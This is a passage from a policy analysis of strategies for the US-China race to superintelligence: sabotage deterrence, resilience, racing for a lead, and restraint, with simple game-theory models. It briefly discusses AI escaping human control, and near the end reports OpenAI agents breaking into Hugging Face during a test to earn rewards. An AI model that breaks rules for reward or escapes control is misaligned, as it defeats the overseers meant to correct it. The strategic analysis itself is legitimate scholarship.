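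Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion from the standard distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Denial convinces the other side that its action will fail, while punishment convinces it that it will suffer for acting even if it succeeds. Strategists generally think denial is less dangerous, but it requires a high chance of success, and Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises about superintelligence that he cites, the American and Chinese sides often sabotage each other's projects covertly, and both continue more slowly. He had not yet seen sabotage, or even missile strikes, halt AI development in such a game, though he admits the sample is small. To make the threat strong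 enough, a state would have to add punishment and accept a much greater risk of war.

Governments are often cautious, though, and a high chance of losing an enormous investment might stop one even if a strict calculation favored proceeding. But Hendrycks and Khoja mainly reply that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to race. Fear of sabotage would steer that rival away from the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, and force it to spend money on protection that it would rather spend on research. If it ignored every warning, other states would have clear evidence of its intentions. These benefits are real, but slowing a race and gaining information about it is less than the original promise that no state would dare to try. Hendrycks and Khoja still consider that promise realistic, and say that in practice no state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected the response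 they describe.

### A slower build-up and a standing temptation

The proposal could plausibly improve arms race stability. A lead is worth less if a rival would sabotage the project before anyone could exploit it, so each country has less reason to speed up when the other does. In Richardson's terms, the reaction coefficient falls. But this effect applies mainly to the last stretch before superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that the United States keep competing below the red line.

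Some of the competition would also shift to protection, secrecy and sabotage. A state that wants to keep its options open will bury or disperse its computing power, hide its progress and build better tools of sabotage, and its rival will see this and do the same. Hendrycks and Khoja count the expense of protection as a point in favour of MAIM because it drains money from research, but the threat no longer works against a project once it is well protected. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then block the attack, which rewards a fast, secret dash when restraint matters most.

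Deterrence by threat of sabotage weakens crisis stability by design. Cold War strategists wanted striking first to be very harmful to the attacker at all times, but a threat of sabotage is believable only if a state would be worse off letting a rival succeed than attacking. Anything that makes an attack on a data centre less tempting, such as stronger defences or a promise of retaliation, also weakens the threat. Crisis stability and a believable threat are compatible only if there is a clear line, and states have strong reasons to hold back until a rival crosses it and to attack once it does.

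MAIM also depends on AI projects remaining easy to disrupt quietly. Hendrycks and Khoja see it as a way to get through some years until states can move to a verifiable regime, but the labs' security is likely to improve over those years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which they call dangerously unstable. A government that saw a recursion beginning would then have to choose between bombing a nuclear power and doing nothing.

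## The case for resilience on the expectation of gradual change

In his essay objecting to MAIM, Mazarr argues that superintelligence will arrive in so many small steps that no single one will force a rival to attack or submit. On that view, a country should prepare by making itself hard to cripple, whether the harm comes from a rival, a terrorist or its own software. Frelinger and Mueller, also writing for RAND, recommend much the same preparation but rely less on a forecast of how AI will develop.

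### Why no single step would be decisive

Mazarr expects AI progress to be very uneven and slow to turn into power. A system might far exceed people in some fields and still make little headway in biology or strategic decision-making, where many causes interact and chance matters a lot. He thinks it will often take years for scientists to validate discoveries and for factories to produce new goods. He also expects developers to need methods beyond today's language models, which would make progress even more uneven. Neither country would then suddenly find the other ahead in everything.

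The best-supported part of this case is that turning an idea into a weapon takes time. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from a University of Pennsylvania institute, the political scientist James Fearon supposes that an AGI works out how to make drone swarms fight brilliantly. People would still have to build the factories, and an army would have to make thousands of further decisions before it could use the swarms. Fearon is especially doubtful that AGI could disarm a nuclear power. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads together, through thousands of steps that nobody can test in realistic conditions, so even an excellent AI could not reliably estimate the odds of success. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial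 Intelligence Era*, had already suggested that AI's effect on national power may take longer to appear than some enthusiasts claim, though they expected it to be large eventually.

Uneven progress across fields is a weaker reason to expect gradual change, because AI might pull ahead first in AI research. Advances there could then speed up progress in the other fields, which is the recursion that MAIM's proponents fear. Mazarr calls a sudden leap unlikely but does not discuss automated AI research directly.

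He instead expects a series of separate dangers, such as someone designing a lethal pathogen with AI's help and trying to make it, hackers using AI to attack critical infrastructure, or an AI system doing serious damage that nobody ordered. In February 2026 he thought the first such cases might come within months. Few of the deliberate attacks would come from a great power, and bombing a rival's data centres would not address them.

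Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives a reason to expect such incidents even from careful organisations. He uses the idea of a "normal accident" from Charles Perrow, who studied industrial disasters. When the parts of a system interact in complicated ways and leave no slack for correcting errors, some failures are inevitable however good the safety devices. Companies are now putting fast-acting AI agents into systems that already fit this description. Agents have leaked sensitive information and wiped companies' code. Jackson cites a 2026 survey of firms using AI in which only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

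Jackson adds that such costs could change which country gains more overall. Suppose two countries each gain 100 a year from advanced AI. The leader starts at once but loses 40 a year to accidents and disruption, while the follower starts three years later and loses 20. The follower's total catches up twelve years after the leader starts and is larger from then on. A government that believed this would see less reason to attack a rival that was about to get advanced AI first.

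The example assumes that an early lead does not compound. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* analyses the conditions under which it does, with economic feedback widening the gap until the follower can hardly compete. Gradual change could therefore leave the follower as far behind as a sudden leap would, though with more warning.

### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr calls his strategy Resilient Equilibrium. Its first step is the reverse of MAIM: the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Washington would also be open about its own posture, visibly refrain from using new AI capabilities to subjugate anyone, and work with Beijing on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and he treats the pledges as a base for further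 measures.

He would also put great effort into intelligence gathering, to follow AI programmes in China and elsewhere, to notice misuse or loss of control early, and to trace attacks to whoever launched them. He expects this work to become more important than reporting on foreign armies as AI advances. The United States would keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind.

The strategy centres on resilience. The country would disperse, conceal, defend and back up its AI sector so that no one could knock it out with a surprise attack. For society as a whole, Mazarr lists much stronger cybersecurity, training for the population, disaster recovery, practice at running essential services in a degraded state, and work on keeping AI systems under control.

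Mazarr wants these measures to recreate guaranteed retaliation, which he considers the true source of the nuclear peace. The victim of an attack would keep so many ways to retaliate that the attacker could not expect to go unpunished.

The threshold model shows how the parts fit together. Let *c* again be the cost to a worried government of continued peace, *s* the chance that a strike on its rival's AI removes the danger, and *r* the cost of the rival's reply. Attacking costs *r* and leaves the danger in place with probability 1 − *s*, so the government does better to attack when

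*s* × *c* > *r*.

If *c* is 80, *s* is 0.6 and *r* is 30, an attack is worthwhile because *c* × *s* is 48, which is more than *r*. Dispersing and hardening the data centres might cut *s* to 0.3, which would lower the product to 24, below *r*. Reassurance and rough equality in AI could have the same effect by halving *c*.

Retaliation adds less than the Cold War comparison implies, for a reason Mueller gives in his own chapter of the Perry World House collection. Nuclear and conventional forces already discourage a large, open attack on either country's AI sector. They do much less to discourage small or ambiguous attacks, and a saboteur who expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation. If the attacker expects a 50% chance of going unidentified, *r* falls to 15 in the example and the attack is worthwhile again, even against hardened targets. Mueller points out that an attack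 subtle enough to conceal may also achieve less, which lowers *s*. He considers better ways of tracing attacks desirable without qualification.

Surviving data centres also differ from surviving missiles in that they are not weapons of reply. They deter mainly by making the attack pointless.

### AGI Rideout

Under the strategy that Frelinger and Mueller call AGI Rideout, the United States would make its AI ecosystem resilient enough to keep working through an attack. It would also develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled military capabilities as they evolve, before they make aggression tempting to the rival.

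The case for resilience draws on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry. Missile submarines and hardened silos allowed a country to ride out an attack, meaning to absorb it and reply afterwards. The countermeasures resemble each navy's constant work to keep its submarines ahead of the other's sensors.

Mueller's earlier chapter identifies laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves, researchers and investors as possible targets of attack. The defender can intercept attacks, hide the targets, harden them, or keep spare capacity, including in allied countries. Hardening means protecting data centres against missiles, software against hackers, and employees against threats and bribes. A country pays for most of these measures in advance, and half-finished protection may be worth little because the attacker can choose whatever is still exposed.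 Private companies own most of the American AI sector, and Mueller expects them to resist measures that slow their work unless the government convinces them of the need.

The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) suggests that the country's AI infrastructure is not yet resilient enough. It argues that overlapping regulations slow construction and concentrate the market, which creates single points of failure on a national scale. It recommends that the government designate AI data centres as the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, with minimum standards for physical and digital security.

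Frelinger and Mueller's strategy does not aim to win the race, because they regard an all-out sprint as a serious danger to the United States. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review, gives their reasoning as follows. The case for a sprint assumes that the United States will reach AGI first, that the benefits will come quickly, that rivals will not attack in the meantime, that the advantage will last, and that society will cope with the disruption. Each assumption may be plausible alone, but if each independently had an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance of all five being right would be only about a third.

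Advocates of resilience want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options open as it can. They do not try to slow the race. A limit on AI would need China's cooperation, while a country can protect its own data centres by itself.

The reviewer reports that the strategy would create a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI. The reviewer sees a contradiction in the second proposal, because Frelinger and Mueller doubt that a state can tell when its rival is close to AGI, yet expect the new centre to spot dangerous applications in time. The difference between the two tasks answers most of this objection. An army has to build and test a new weapon before it can threaten anyone with it, and that work leaves traces, whereas an advance inside a laboratory may leave none.

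### What leaders would have to believe

Mazarr concedes that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality, since a government that expected AI to bring a sudden and overwhelming advantage might attack even if it were wrong. But he thinks leaders on all sides will see that progress is slow and uneven, and that this will calm them. Mueller goes further and argues that leaders' expectations about the pace of progress matter more for deterrence than the actual pace.

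RAND's own exercises give reason to doubt that decision-makers will all expect the same thing. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would require cutting short the government's usual procedures. Participants' estimates of how much time they had depended on how they defined AGI. Players risk nothing in an exercise, but these players, responding to the same scenario, disagreed about how aggressive the American response should be.

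RAND has not committed itself to gradual change either. In September 2026 it published a broader strategy for the United States, summarised in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). The strategy lists whether anyone can gain a decisive advantage as one of its main uncertainties, and recommends spending money now to keep options open.

Mueller advises the country in the lead not to oversell the military potential of AGI, whereas MAIM depends on rivals fearing it. He recognises that Washington has limited influence here, because AI companies have a louder voice and raise money by making large claims.

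Even a shared belief in gradual change would not remove the motive for a preventive attack. A king who invades a faster-growing neighbour is reacting to a trend that takes decades. But slow decline gives a government time to try something other than war. Mueller suggests that China's leaders could be content to let the United States reach AGI first, learn what they can through espionage, and expect to put the technology to better use.

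### Whether staying level feeds the build-up

China could reasonably share Mazarr's aim of never falling decisively behind, and each country would then try to keep up with the other's progress. A RAND game-theory study published in December 2025 found that the race to AGI could become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country speeds up for fear that slowing down would give the other a decisive advantage, although both would be better off if both held back.

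Richardson's equations suggest that the outcome depends on how close to parity is close enough. Suppose two identical countries start at 20 units. In each round, both move halfway to a target, then add 10 units for commercial reasons that would exist without a rival.

| Each country's target | Level after 30 rounds | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the rival's level | 161 | Growth fades and the level settles at 200 |
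| Equal to the rival | 320 | Both add 10 units every round without end |
| 10% above the rival | 751 | Growth keeps getting faster |

The expense of data centres would slow all three build-ups. Mazarr's wording fits more than one row, since he writes both of not falling decisively behind and of "staying even". A government that cannot measure its rival's progress will probably also want a safety margin, which moves it towards the bottom row.

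The best defence of Resilient Equilibrium here is that a resilient country can tolerate a small lag and settle for the top row. But Mueller warns that racing hard makes it more difficult to reassure a rival, who will believe actions over words. Some resilience measures also look like racing. For example, the American Security Project wants more data centres for redundancy, but China would have trouble telling backup capacity from capacity built for racing.

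### Whether there is time to build it

Mueller assumes that AGI will not appear before the 2030s and that economies and armed forces will then need more than a few years to absorb it. Resilience looks achievable on that schedule, but the defender's own projects can take decades. In a scenario from a paper on international security published by OpenAI, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, scientists would have made a century's worth of progress. The last of the twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have had its first deployment, but the science of detecting it would already be fifty years ahead of what was once expected by the time it retired.

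Construction raises the same problem. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth, and that countries with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures quickly enough to keep a credible deterrent. The delays Fearon describes would also slow the attacker, who has to manufacture the new sensors and spread them across the oceans. But they would protect the defender less if AI sped up factories as well as research and only one side had that AI.

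Governments can start on other kinds of resilience without knowing how fast AI will improve. Sytsma (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, draws on 26 games about economic disruption caused by AI to identify the plans and capabilities that players thought a country would need to have in place beforehand. Governments cannot prepare countermeasures to new weapons in the same way, because nobody yet knows what the weapons will be. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a nuclear state without comparable AI could not strengthen its forces fast enough and would eventually lose its power. If that is right, Resilient Equilibrium still requires states to try to keep pace in AI, even though doing so may feed the build-up.

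## The case for moving fast to end uncertainty or secure a clear lead

Some writers think speed could make the contest safer, although supporters of deterrence and of resilience both regard an all-out sprint to superintelligence as dangerous. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the danger lies in a long period when nobody knows what anyone else has, which a faster arrival of AGI would shorten. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the AI company Anthropic see the danger in a close race instead, and argue that the United States should get far enough ahead to be able to slow down.

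### Shortening the murky period

Kreps made her case in "Racing Toward Clarity", a September 2025 chapter in the Perry World House collection. She calls the years before AGI arrives the "pre-AGI zone". Governments then know something important is coming, but they cannot tell how capable a rival's systems are, what the rival intends, or what would provoke it. She expects this uncertainty to worsen the security dilemma and sometimes to tempt a state into a preventive attack. AI is harder to judge than missiles because much of the progress lies in data and private code that outsiders cannot count. Companies also do most of the work on their own timetables, so a business decision could start a crisis no government wanted.

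Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year of the uncertain period carries a 2 percent chance of war. The total risk is about 33 percent over twenty years and 10 percent over five. Shortening the period therefore makes war much less likely, provided the yearly risk stays the same. If a faster race raised the yearly risk to 8 percent, five years would be about as dangerous as twenty years at 2 percent. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed raises the risk, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety.

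Kreps's historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba and to several near misses. The example supports her view of uncertainty better than her view of speed, because the uncertainty lasted for years after the atomic bomb arrived. American spy satellites eventually reduced the uncertainty by making it possible to count Soviet missiles. But they also showed that the Soviet Union was far behind, and American officials said so publicly in October 1961. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year partly to close that gap quickly.

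Kreps also expects AGI itself to make crises easier to manage. She argues that most crises escalate because adversaries misread each other. An AGI could model the economic blowback from sanctions, the domestic effects of a blockade, or the chance that a fight between proxies would spread, and warn leaders of consequences they had missed. She thinks a single system under United Nations control is implausible, so governments and companies would build their own systems and agree on common ways to test them, state their assumptions and present results. If rivals' systems gave similar forecasts, leaders would have a shared view of where a move might lead, even if they trusted each other no more.

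Such forecasts would help most against preemptive war. In the threshold model, they could correct a government's exaggerated estimate of *p*, the chance that its rival is about to attack. They would do less about *c*, the cost of continued peace, because an accurate forecast might confirm to a declining state that its position will get worse. Kreps acknowledges that systems could share flawed assumptions, and that a rare error could pass through several stages of a decision and cause an escalation. She therefore recommends that armed forces start testing these systems early and agree in advance on what to do when one fails.

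Kreps's argument also depends partly on her timetable. She assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, with forerunners arriving sooner, which leaves a long period of uncertainty to shorten. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade. If AGI does arrive that soon, speeding up would save less time.

### Whether a fast race can be an open one

Kreps assumes moderate transparency, in which rival governments and companies could see benchmark results, the scale of training and the amount of computing power in use, while model designs and training data stayed private. She admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that opens up while its rival hides may put itself at a disadvantage, and China might decide that secrecy serves it better. She replies that even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic miscalculation, so they can open up in small steps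 that each side can verify. Auditing hardware, tracking computing power and monitoring electricity use could reveal much without intrusive inspections.

The collection's editors think the dispute between Kreps and Brundage depends partly on whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to promote secrecy, but observe that the United States and China have not yet reached the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. The paper adds that Chinese labs now seem to be keeping their best models proprietary.

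A company can still disclose what a model does while restricting access to it. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The model can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. Anthropic publicised what the model could do, which is close to the transparency Kreps has in mind. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst responded that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun. The disclosure reduced uncertainty about American capabilities, but it also gave China a new reason to worry.

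### What a wide lead would buy

Aschenbrenner argued for a clear lead in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects the United States to need time during an intelligence explosion to make sure it can control its systems, perhaps by delaying for six months or by moving much of its computing power to safety research. A country with a two-year lead could delay for six months and still be eighteen months ahead, but a country with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so it would probably not stop at all. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the same calculation in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. He suggested spending six months of a two-year lead on safety but conceded that the plan might not work.

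Anthropic restated the argument in May 2026, saying that in a close race companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The company wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and believes that safety talks with China would go best with that lead. It estimated that the United States was then ahead by "at least several months", so a six-month delay might have erased the American lead.

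Aschenbrenner does not see a treaty as an alternative to securing a clear lead. Like Schelling, he thinks there is less to gain from cheating when arsenals are large, and he points out that the arms agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads. He considers an agreement made while technology is changing fast far less stable, because one side could overwhelm the others with a secret crash programme. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, he argues, the temptation to cheat would be too great for any agreement to last.

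A country can also widen its lead by slowing its rival. Anthropic recommends tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation, in which a lab trains its own model on the outputs of a competitor's. It expects a lead in computing power to grow, because more computing power allows more experiments and AI increasingly helps to build its successors. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects that this case depends on short timelines. Over a decade or more, the controls could push China to develop its own advanced chips faster and leave it less exposed to later restrictions. The arguments for ending uncertainty and for securing a lead are therefore hard to combine. If AGI is 15 to 30 years away, as Kreps assumes, an American lead built on export controls may fade before AGI arrives. If it is two years away, the period of uncertainty is already short, and moving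 faster would do little to shorten it.

The leader would also have to use its lead to proceed cautiously. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would, because the Trump administration has announced that it seeks global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be safe. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Some caution may not require a large lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would set the United States back perhaps 1 or 2 percent in the race, compared with its tenfold advantage in computing power. That estimate covers ordinary safety rules, which would set it back much less than a six-month halt during an intelligence explosion.

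### Whether the laggard would give up

Aschenbrenner expects that China, once it knows it cannot win, will have no option but to negotiate. Richardson considered a similar possibility for arms races and added a term for submission to his equations. A country's reaction to its rival becomes

*k*·*y* × (1 − *d*·(*y* − *x*)),

where *y* − *x* is the rival's lead and *d* measures how quickly a lead discourages the country behind. Suppose the rival has 100 units, *k* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.01. A country that trails by 20 units adds 16 in response, while one that trails by 80 adds only 4. If China behaved like this, a wide American lead would calm the build-up.

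The Soviet Union did not stop competing when the United States had a clear lead in nuclear weapons. In 1962 the United States had several times as many, and the Soviet Union responded to its humiliation over Cuba with a build-up that brought it to rough parity by the early 1970s. Aschenbrenner himself expects China to make extraordinary efforts once its leaders understand what is at stake.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) partly supports the lead argument with a formal model in which two states choose between racing, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for both, and pausing, which slows them down. It builds on earlier models in which close competition and knowledge of a rival's progress both lead states to skimp on safety. When the two states are almost level, they both race unless they rate the harm from losing control of superintelligence very high.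 When the gap is wide, the leader may find it rational to pause, as Aschenbrenner hopes. But the laggard may then keep racing, because the pause gives it a small chance to overtake, an outcome the paper calls "Subversion". To deter the laggard from racing, the leader would have to keep part of its lead, so it could give up less of it for safety.

### The laggard's reason to strike

The states in that model can only race or pause. A real laggard could also attack, and advocates of a lead describe the laggard's future in terms that would frighten any government. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He also thinks superintelligence could probably disarm a nuclear power. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that a country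 three years behind could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

A government that believed this would put *c* very high. It would also have to act early, before the leader turned its AI into missile defences or drone swarms. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous", at least at first. The attack could fall on Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, rather than on American soil. He compares Taiwan's position to that of Berlin in 1960 if it had held most of the world's uranium. Rendall and colleagues also warn that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

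Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 treats an overwhelming American advantage in AI as a powerful deterrent to aggression. That advantage might well deter China if it were content to wait, but a preventive attacker strikes before the advantage is complete. Partly to head off a last attempt at sabotage, Aschenbrenner proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, while China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

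China would have to believe the promise. Patell and Guest (2026) identify two obstacles in *Demonstrating Restraint*. First, breaking a promise normally damages a state's reputation and invites retaliation, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer care. Second, American intentions could change, either because new leaders took office or because dominance made the existing ones more ambitious. Gestures of goodwill that required sacrifice would not make the promise credible. An aggressive government has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, so it would willingly make the same sacrifices and break its word later.

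Patell and Guest find that reassuring a rival is much easier when the rival is unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would use one to destroy other states. The attack condition from the discussion of resilience, *s* × *c* > *r*, shows why. If *s* is 0.6 and *r* is 30, China attacks when it expects *c* to exceed 50. Suppose *c* is 80 if the United States gains a decisive advantage and breaks its promise, and 10 otherwise.

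| Chance, in China's view, that the United States gains a decisive advantage | How likely China must think it that the promise will hold |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 43% |
| 75% | More than 24% |
| 60% | More than 5% |
| 50% | No promise needed |

Aschenbrenner would offer his deal once American victory was clear, which puts it in the top row of the table, where the offer would be hardest to believe. The openness that Kreps recommends could move China up the table if it showed that a decisive advantage was close, or down if it showed that none was possible. An offer made while the outcome was still in doubt would need much less trust, but China would also have more hope of winning and less reason to accept American terms.

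## The case for restraining the race

China would find it hard to trust the promises of a United States that had won the race to superintelligence, but such promises would be unnecessary if neither country tried to win. Advocates of restraint see the race as the main danger. Some want a treaty against building superintelligence, while others mainly want the United States to put safety first and avoid provoking China into a race.

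### The Manhattan trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind such a programme are also the best reasons not to start it.

The case for racing depends on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage to the state that built it first. That would require AI to improve in a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere before it was complete. The leap would also have to be large enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent. The second assumption is that governments understand the stakes and act rationally to protect their survival. If China did not see what was at stake, it would not be racing, and the United States would have no rival to beat. Katzke and Futerman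 argue that anyone who holds both assumptions should expect a race to bring war, loss of control and a dangerous concentration of power. They do not defend the assumptions themselves.

War is likely because a government that understood the importance of superintelligence would see a rival's project to build it as a threat to its existence. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might race without provoking an attack. China might not grasp the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race. The United States might hide its project, but the data centres, power use, supply chains and movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might not attack because it thought it could win the race, but it would think so only if the race were close.

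Aschenbrenner proposes using part of an American lead to work on safety, but a lead long enough for a six-month halt might also frighten China into attacking. A lead too short to frighten China would leave no time for the halt. China could keep pace by stealing American models, but preventing the theft would give it more reason to attack.

The argument treats a government's awareness as all or nothing, which makes war look more certain than it is. A government would join a race, which costs money, at a lower level of worry than it would attack a nuclear power, which could destroy its cities in reply. In the earlier example, where an attack has a 60 percent chance of working and the reply causes a loss of 30, China attacks only if it expects a loss of more than 50 from continued peace. It might well fund a crash programme if it expected a loss of only 20. It would then race without attacking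 at expected losses between 20 and 50.

The risk of losing control of the AI does not depend on what China does. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that a system able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped control. The sudden leap in capability that would give the winner a decisive advantage would also leave little time to develop new methods of control, and methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on much stronger ones. A race would also draw money and researchers away from work on control.

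Even a superintelligence that stayed under human control could destroy the democracy the United States was racing to protect. The few people who directed it, whether in a company or a security agency, would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans that the country had over China, which would make a coup much easier. Democratic oversight would take time and openness, and a race discourages both.

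### Accidents and automated war

Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, argues for restraint in the Perry World House collection on grounds that depend less on anyone's grand strategy. He warns of developers cutting corners on safety and of a "flash war", in which automated military systems on two sides react to each other and escalate before people can step in. The name recalls the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another. Two hostile armed forces have no common authority that could halt a war the way a stock exchange can halt trading.

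Brundage also thinks unrestrained competition could carry countries past points of no return within months. The talks that produced the 1972 arms agreements took two and a half years. If he is right about the speed, governments that wait for clear evidence of danger before negotiating will probably start too late.

Rendall and colleagues name three risks of a race: the United States might lose it, it might lead to war, and humanity might lose control of AI. They worry that a race would encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. A weaker state that was losing ground might be tempted by something like the Soviet "dead hand" system, which was built to launch a retaliatory strike if the country's leaders were killed. Rivals might also misjudge who was stronger. A government might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces, and both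 sides might go to war expecting to win.

Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful than Katzke and Futerman that preventive war would occur, partly because of the complacency and fear of nuclear war discussed under MAIM, and partly because cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's programme. These arguments weaken the prediction of war, but they don't justify racing, since there is no need to beat a government that is too complacent to attack. The worry is that governments could let their companies race while they thought superintelligence was science fiction, then suddenly become convinced it was possible when a rival's AI was visibly improving itself.

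The paper treats loss of control as the gravest of the three risks. Developers train AI systems with rewards that only roughly capture what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn them. As evidence that some systems knowingly break rules to earn rewards, the paper cites investigations of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in 2026. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 percent or higher.

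A race makes this worse through the unilateralist's curse. If several developers judge separately whether a system is safe, the least cautious one decides for everybody. If ten developers each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40 percent. A 2020 survey counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, although few of them could afford to compete at the frontier today.

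### When two rivals can both hold back

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In a trust dilemma, each country prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only for fear that the other will. If the race were a prisoner's dilemma, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did, so the race could be unavoidable even if it was bad for both.

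States need less trust in each other to agree on restraint when the race is more dangerous. In the paper's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one left behind gets 0. (The printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, but the argument only works this way round.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be more than 50 percent.

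A government may race to build superintelligence even if it thinks its rival will probably hold back. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that is about to develop superintelligence and is 90 percent confident of controlling it. The government sees a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. If it cares only about its own survival, it will accept a 10 percent risk of catastrophe to avoid a 20 percent risk. It would hold back if an agreement convinced it that the chance of China going ahead was below 10 percent.

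Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when each kind of game applies. Two identical countries each choose between a normal pace of development and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost *c*, which represents accidents, misuse and war. At equal speeds each has an even chance of arriving first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Accelerating against a rival that keeps to the normal pace pays when

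(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is the gain from a better chance of coming first. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, so the gain is 20. The table shows what each country can expect.

| Shared cost | Both at normal pace | Accelerates alone | Left at normal pace | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 |

When the shared cost is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. When it is 30, neither wants to accelerate alone, so it is stable for both to keep to the normal pace. It is also stable for both to accelerate, because once one country has accelerated, the other cannot avoid the shared cost by keeping to the normal pace. In this model, a country should keep to the normal pace only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is greater than the gain from accelerating divided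 by the shared cost. This threshold is two thirds when the shared cost is 30 and one fifth when it is 100.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose over many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each and some income from ordinary AI in the meantime. In the simplest version, where each country sticks to one pace throughout, that income can determine whether restraint is stable. With a shared cost of 10 and a 10 percent chance of AGI arriving each round, restraint is stable only if a country earns at least 1.1 more per round from mutual restraint than it would by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn at least 10 more. With a shared cost of 30, restraint is stable even if accelerating alone earns up to 1.1 more per round when the chance is 10 percent, or up to 10 more when it is 50 percent. So as AGI comes closer, restraint becomes harder to maintain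 if the prize outweighs the danger and easier if the danger outweighs the prize.

The model leaves out important factors. It assumes that governments set the pace, although companies do most of the work, and that the two countries are equally placed. Roussel and colleagues found that a country well behind its rival may keep racing even if the leader pauses.

### When a shared catastrophe restrains a race

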